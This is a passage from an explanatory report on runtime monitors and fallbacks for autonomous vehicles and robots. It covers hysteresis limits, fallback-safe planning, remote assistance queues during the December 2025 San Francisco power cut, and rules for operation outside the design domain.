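A score that hovers around a single limit makes the system switch back and forth. In the invented trace below, the car takes one reading per second. With one limit, it uses its fallback whenever the score is at least 0.60. With two limits, it switches to the fallback at 0.60 and returns to normal driving only when the score falls to 0.40.

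| Second | Score | One limit | Two limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | Normal | Normal |
| 2 | 0.61 | Fallback | Fallback |
| 3 | 0.58 | Normal | Fallback |
| 4 | 0.62 | Fallback | Fallback |
| 5 | 0.57 | Normal | Fallback |
| 6 | 0.61 | Fallback | Fallback |
| 7 | 0.55 | Normal | Fallback |
| 8 | 0.46 | Normal | Fallback |
| 9 | 0.39 | Normal | Normal |
| 10 | 0.43 | Normal | Normal |

The car switches six times with one limit and twice with two. Engineers call the use of two limits hysteresis, and thermostats use it to avoid turning a boiler on and off every few seconds. The disadvantage is that the car stays in the fallback longer, here for four extra seconds with a score below 0.60.

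The gap between the limits should be large compared with the score's random variation. Suppose readings are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.03. If their average is 0.60, a car with a single limit at 0.60 switches every two seconds on average. With limits at 0.40 and 0.60, the car switches most often when the average is 0.50, which is 3.3 standard deviations from each limit. It then switches about once in 2,300 readings, or every 38 minutes.

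Even with two limits, the car can keep switching in and out of the fallback, because the fallback can change the score. If slowing down removes motion blur, the score may fall below 0.40, but the blur will return when the car speeds up again. Raising the speed in small steps would help. A parked car may never resume, because its camera keeps recording the same scene. A batch of its frames may look less and less like the varied training data, so the score may never fall far enough. The car needs other evidence that conditions have improved, such as a weather report or a person's approval.

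### Keeping a fallback within reach

An alarm is of little use if it comes when no safe response is left. Suppose a car can see 40 metres of clear road, brakes at 5 m/s², and has a monitor that takes t seconds to detect a failure. To stop within the clear stretch, its speed v must satisfy

v · t + v² / (2 × 5) ≤ 40

The longer the monitor takes to detect a shift, the more slowly the car has to drive, even when nothing is wrong. For a large shift, the delays calculated earlier were 1.2 seconds with a 120-frame window and 4.4 seconds with a 1,500-frame window. The car can drive at up to 54 km/h with the first delay and 28 km/h with the second.

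*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) builds this requirement into the controller. Model predictive control (MPC) plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step, and then plans again. The paper's version makes two plans each time. The normal plan uses the neural network's estimates to carry out the task. The fallback plan can use only measurements that stay reliable when the network fails, and it must end in a "recovery set", the states in which the robot can stay safe without the network. For a delivery drone, this could be every landed position that is not on a road.

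Let X be the set of safe states and X_R the recovery set. Let R_k be all the states the robot could reach after k steps of the fallback plan, allowing for any wind and any estimation error within stated bounds. The plans must satisfy three conditions:

- R_k lies inside X at every step from 0 to T.
- R_{T+1} lies inside X_R.
- Both plans begin with the same action.

Both plans start with the same action, so if the alarm sounds after that action, the robot has already completed the first step of its fallback plan, and the remaining steps still lead to the recovery set. If no alarm sounds, the robot makes two new plans. The guarantee holds as long as the alarm sounds no later than the first time the estimation error goes outside its bounds.

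In one simulation, a drone had to cross a road on which it must not land. It slowed down and kept a landing place on the near side within reach until it found a plan that would let it land on the far side. A second drone, which looked for a landing place only after its vision had failed, crashed onto the road. Both drones had a perfect monitor, so the difference came from planning.

A second simulation used an imperfect monitor. A network steered an aircraft along a runway by estimating its heading and its distance from the centre line. The team had trained the network on 40,000 images from clear mornings, and then added rain, snow and darkness. The monitor scored each camera image by how much error a second network made in reconstructing it. That network had learned from the same clear mornings, so the score is a kind of distance from the training data. The fallback was to brake to a stop.

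To set the limit, they recorded 100 runs and, for each run with an excessive estimation error, noted the score when the first such error occurred. They then set the limit below most of these scores. This bounds the share of failures that the monitor misses, whereas the conformal limits described earlier bound false alarms on successful runs. The method requires at least 20 recorded failures for a miss rate of 5%.

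In 900 test runs, the miss rate stayed within its bound at every setting, and the false-alarm rate was close to zero for bounds as low as 5%. With the bound at 10%, no aircraft left the runway. More than 80% of the aircraft that stopped would have failed if they had continued.

These results depend on the calibration runs having the same mix of weather as the test runs. The bound grows looser as the two mixes differ, and it might be of little use at an airport with a new kind of weather. The only safety condition on the aircraft's position was that it stay on the runway, so a stopped aircraft counted as safe even though another aircraft might need to land there. The method also doesn't allow a return to normal operation after an alarm, so it doesn't address when to resume.

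### Switching on a predicted failure

A robot can also switch controllers because it predicts a failure, regardless of how familiar the scene is. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) tested this in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* using a robot arm, two switching rules, and a world model, which is a network that predicts how an embedding z of the scene will change after each action.

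The first rule keeps the planned action a as long as Q(z, a) > ε, where Q is the smallest safety margin predicted if the robot takes this action and then acts as safely as it can. This rule also keeps a fallback available, because it rejects any action after which even the safest behaviour would fail. The second rule simulates the next few planned steps and switches to a prepared backup plan if the predicted chance of failure reaches a limit at any step.

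For the first rule, the arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. It had to act early because the wax could keep melting after leaving the heat. In 20 trials, a version with an ordinary camera and a thermal camera always lifted the pan in time, while a version with only the ordinary camera failed in 85% of the trials. For the second rule, the arm tipped an opaque bottle full of rice, and the team recorded the predictions without letting the robot switch. The camera-only model predicted a chance of failure below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused a spill. With a touch sensor added, this happened only once.

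The thermal image removed 80% of the uncertainty about whether the wax was too hot, compared with 22% for the ordinary image. A distance computed from the ordinary images would probably also be poor at detecting overheated wax, since wax just above the limit looks much like wax just below it. Kim and colleagues improved the camera-only robot by using the extra sensors during training, but it then became more cautious.

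### Handing over to a person

A driver who has been reading needs time to look up and understand the traffic before steering. UN Regulation 157, which covers cars that keep their lane automatically, normally gives the driver at least ten seconds to respond before the car begins to stop by itself. In ten seconds, a car travels 139 metres at 50 km/h and 361 metres at 130 km/h. If the alarm means the steering network is unreliable, the car must not depend on it for those ten seconds. A handover therefore needs an early warning or a second controller that can steer in the meantime.

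Robotaxis have no driver on board, so they send requests for help to staff elsewhere. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes how the largest American operator handles these requests. Its remote assistants give advice, which the car may use or reject, but they don't drive the car. Messages typically take 0.15 seconds each way between the car and American centres, and 0.25 seconds for centres abroad. About 70 assistants are on duty for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars.

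This ratio works only while few cars need help at once. Suppose 20 assistants serve 800 cars and each request takes half a minute, so they can answer 40 requests a minute. If each car drives for an hour between requests, the cars make about 13 requests a minute and rarely wait. If something unusual happens across the city and each car drives for only five minutes between requests, the assistants can't keep up. They need 20 minutes to serve all 800 cars once, so in every 20 minutes each car spends 5 minutes driving, half a minute getting help and 14.5 minutes waiting.

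| Situation | Average wait | Cars waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | Almost none | Almost none |
| Request after every 5 minutes of driving | 14.5 minutes | 580 |
| Same, with twice the staff | 4.5 minutes | 360 |
| Request after every 50 minutes of driving | Almost none | Almost none |

Doubling the staff still leaves almost half the fleet waiting, while cutting requests to a tenth removes the queue. Unfamiliar conditions tend to affect many cars at once, so a limit that suits one car may be too strict for a fleet.

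### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car first asks a remote assistant to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog and added to congestion. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) describes videos of cars stuck at junctions with their hazard lights on.

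Waymo (2026) gives a timeline in a later filing to California's utilities regulator. Some lights failed as early as noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. Requests rose well above the usual level at about 5 pm, and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo notes that some of the stops had other causes, such as congestion and erratic drivers.

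The city's account is more critical. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, at least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires. People had to retrieve cars at least 63 times, which fits Waymo's figure of just under 4% of stops. SFCTA also states that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this figure probably counts stops, not cars. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials cited nearly 1,600 stoppages from Waymo's data.

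Lost connections may have contributed to the delays. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also disrupted mobile networks. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith considers this possibility but also suggests that operators may be poor at sorting and assigning requests when there are too many. He observed that some stalled robotaxis were blocking others, so the order in which assistants help them matters. Waymo attributes the delays to the backlog.

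The power cut is good evidence that handover can fail when many vehicles send requests at once. It also shows that the harm from a stop depends on where the car is and how many others have stopped, so the fallback cost in the earlier rule can rise sharply during an emergency. It is not evidence for or against proximity scores, because neither of Waymo's accounts mentions a distance from training data. Waymo describes requests to confirm what to do at dark lights, and says its cars recognised the dark lights in the vast majority of cases.

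Waymo's changes address the whole fleet. An alert now warns staff when requests about dark lights suddenly increase. Like the batch tests described earlier, it detects a pattern that no single car can detect. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. In the invented example, reducing requests helped more than adding staff. But Waymo had not shown the city how it would staff the next emergency. At a hearing in March 2026, its representatives declined to say when they would increase capacity. Later that month, Senator Edward Markey asked the federal road-safety regulator to investigate remote assistance across the industry, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

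### Launching at a new site, collecting data and retraining

Engineers can also use scores for decisions that take days or months. Before launching in a new city, they can have people drive there while the network runs without controlling the car, and compare the new frames with the training data. Suppose 3% of the new frames lie farther from the training data than 99% of the calibration frames did. Such frames are then three times as common as they were in calibration, and engineers can check whether they come from, say, trams or steep hills. If trams are the cause, they might launch only on routes without trams while they collect more data.

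The aircraft simulation suggests that preparing a monitor for a new site can take much less data than retraining the network. Calibration took 100 runs, compared with 40,000 labelled images for the original network. But all a calibrated monitor does is stop the aircraft when the network fails. At a rainy airport, the aircraft might stop so often that the network would need retraining anyway.

California's regulator asked whether companies should have to submit a new statement of readiness after certain changes to their approved operating conditions. Waymo opposed such a requirement in its filing, arguing that established operators have already shown their vehicles' on-road experience. Comparing frames from the old and new areas would be one way to check how far that experience carries over.

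Fleets record more data than anyone can label, so engineers must choose what to label. Sinha and colleagues warn against storing data only after a failure, because a reliable robot rarely fails even when its individual components often err. They recommend labelling the inputs on which the model is most uncertain. Those labels help with retraining, but engineers still need a random sample to estimate the error rate. For example, if they can label 1,000 frames, they could choose 700 that are far from the training data or that the model is uncertain about, and pick the other 300 at random.

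When labels are missing, engineers often use the distance itself to judge how well a model is performing. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 works, describes shifts in inputs and predictions as common proxies for performance. Many shifts are harmless, so engineers should normally investigate an alert before retraining the model. Hodge and colleagues recommend an update strategy that defines how to respond immediately to an alert, assess its impact and fix the problem.

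Retraining can make the score misleading. Once engineers add foggy frames to the training data, new foggy frames will lie close to it, so the alarms will stop even if the network still steers badly in fog. Engineers should therefore test the retrained network on foggy trips kept out of training, and reset the limit only if its errors have fallen.

### What rules require outside the operational design domain

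Rules mostly refer to the written operational design domain (ODD) and to the manufacturer's safety evidence, not to distance from training data.

A UN forum adopted the main international rules for driverless cars on 24 June 2026. In a treaty notice about the draft regulation, numbered 185, the United Nations (2026) gives countries six months to object. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports that the rules take effect in January 2027. According to UN News (2026), automated driving must match or exceed a competent human driver, and manufacturers must monitor and report how their vehicles perform in service. Manufacturers must also make a safety case, a documented argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk, and run a safety management system, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing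 fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* covers operational design domains (ODDs) and how a system should perform in normal, critical and failure situations. A proposed amendment listed by GlobalAutoRegs replaces the term "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". None of these descriptions mentions a required statistical score, though a manufacturer could use such a score as evidence in its safety case.

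The definition of an acceptable fallback remains disputed. Smith has argued for years that SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, should set a minimum for the safe state a car must reach. A level 4 car must reach that state without human help. Smith argues that level 3 would be a more accurate label for a car that merely pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not.

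The European Union Aviation Safety Agency comes closer to asking for a comparison with training data. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, it asks developers to monitor whether inputs stay within the system's operating limits, in both range and distribution. The guidance is not binding and doesn't prescribe a particular distance or threshold. The German specification DIN SPEC 92005, on uncertainty in machine learning, cites SafeML, according to *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025), but the citation doesn't make the method mandatory.

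Written conditions are easier to inspect than a statistical score. A car can check its location against a map and its speed against a limit, and an inspector can repeat the check. But an input can satisfy every written condition and still be unlike the training data, as in Hodge and colleagues' example of the rare European road sign. The San Francisco cars were probably within their ODD, since Waymo had designed them to handle dark traffic lights. If so, a check on written conditions would not have stopped them or shown that so many would soon be waiting for help.
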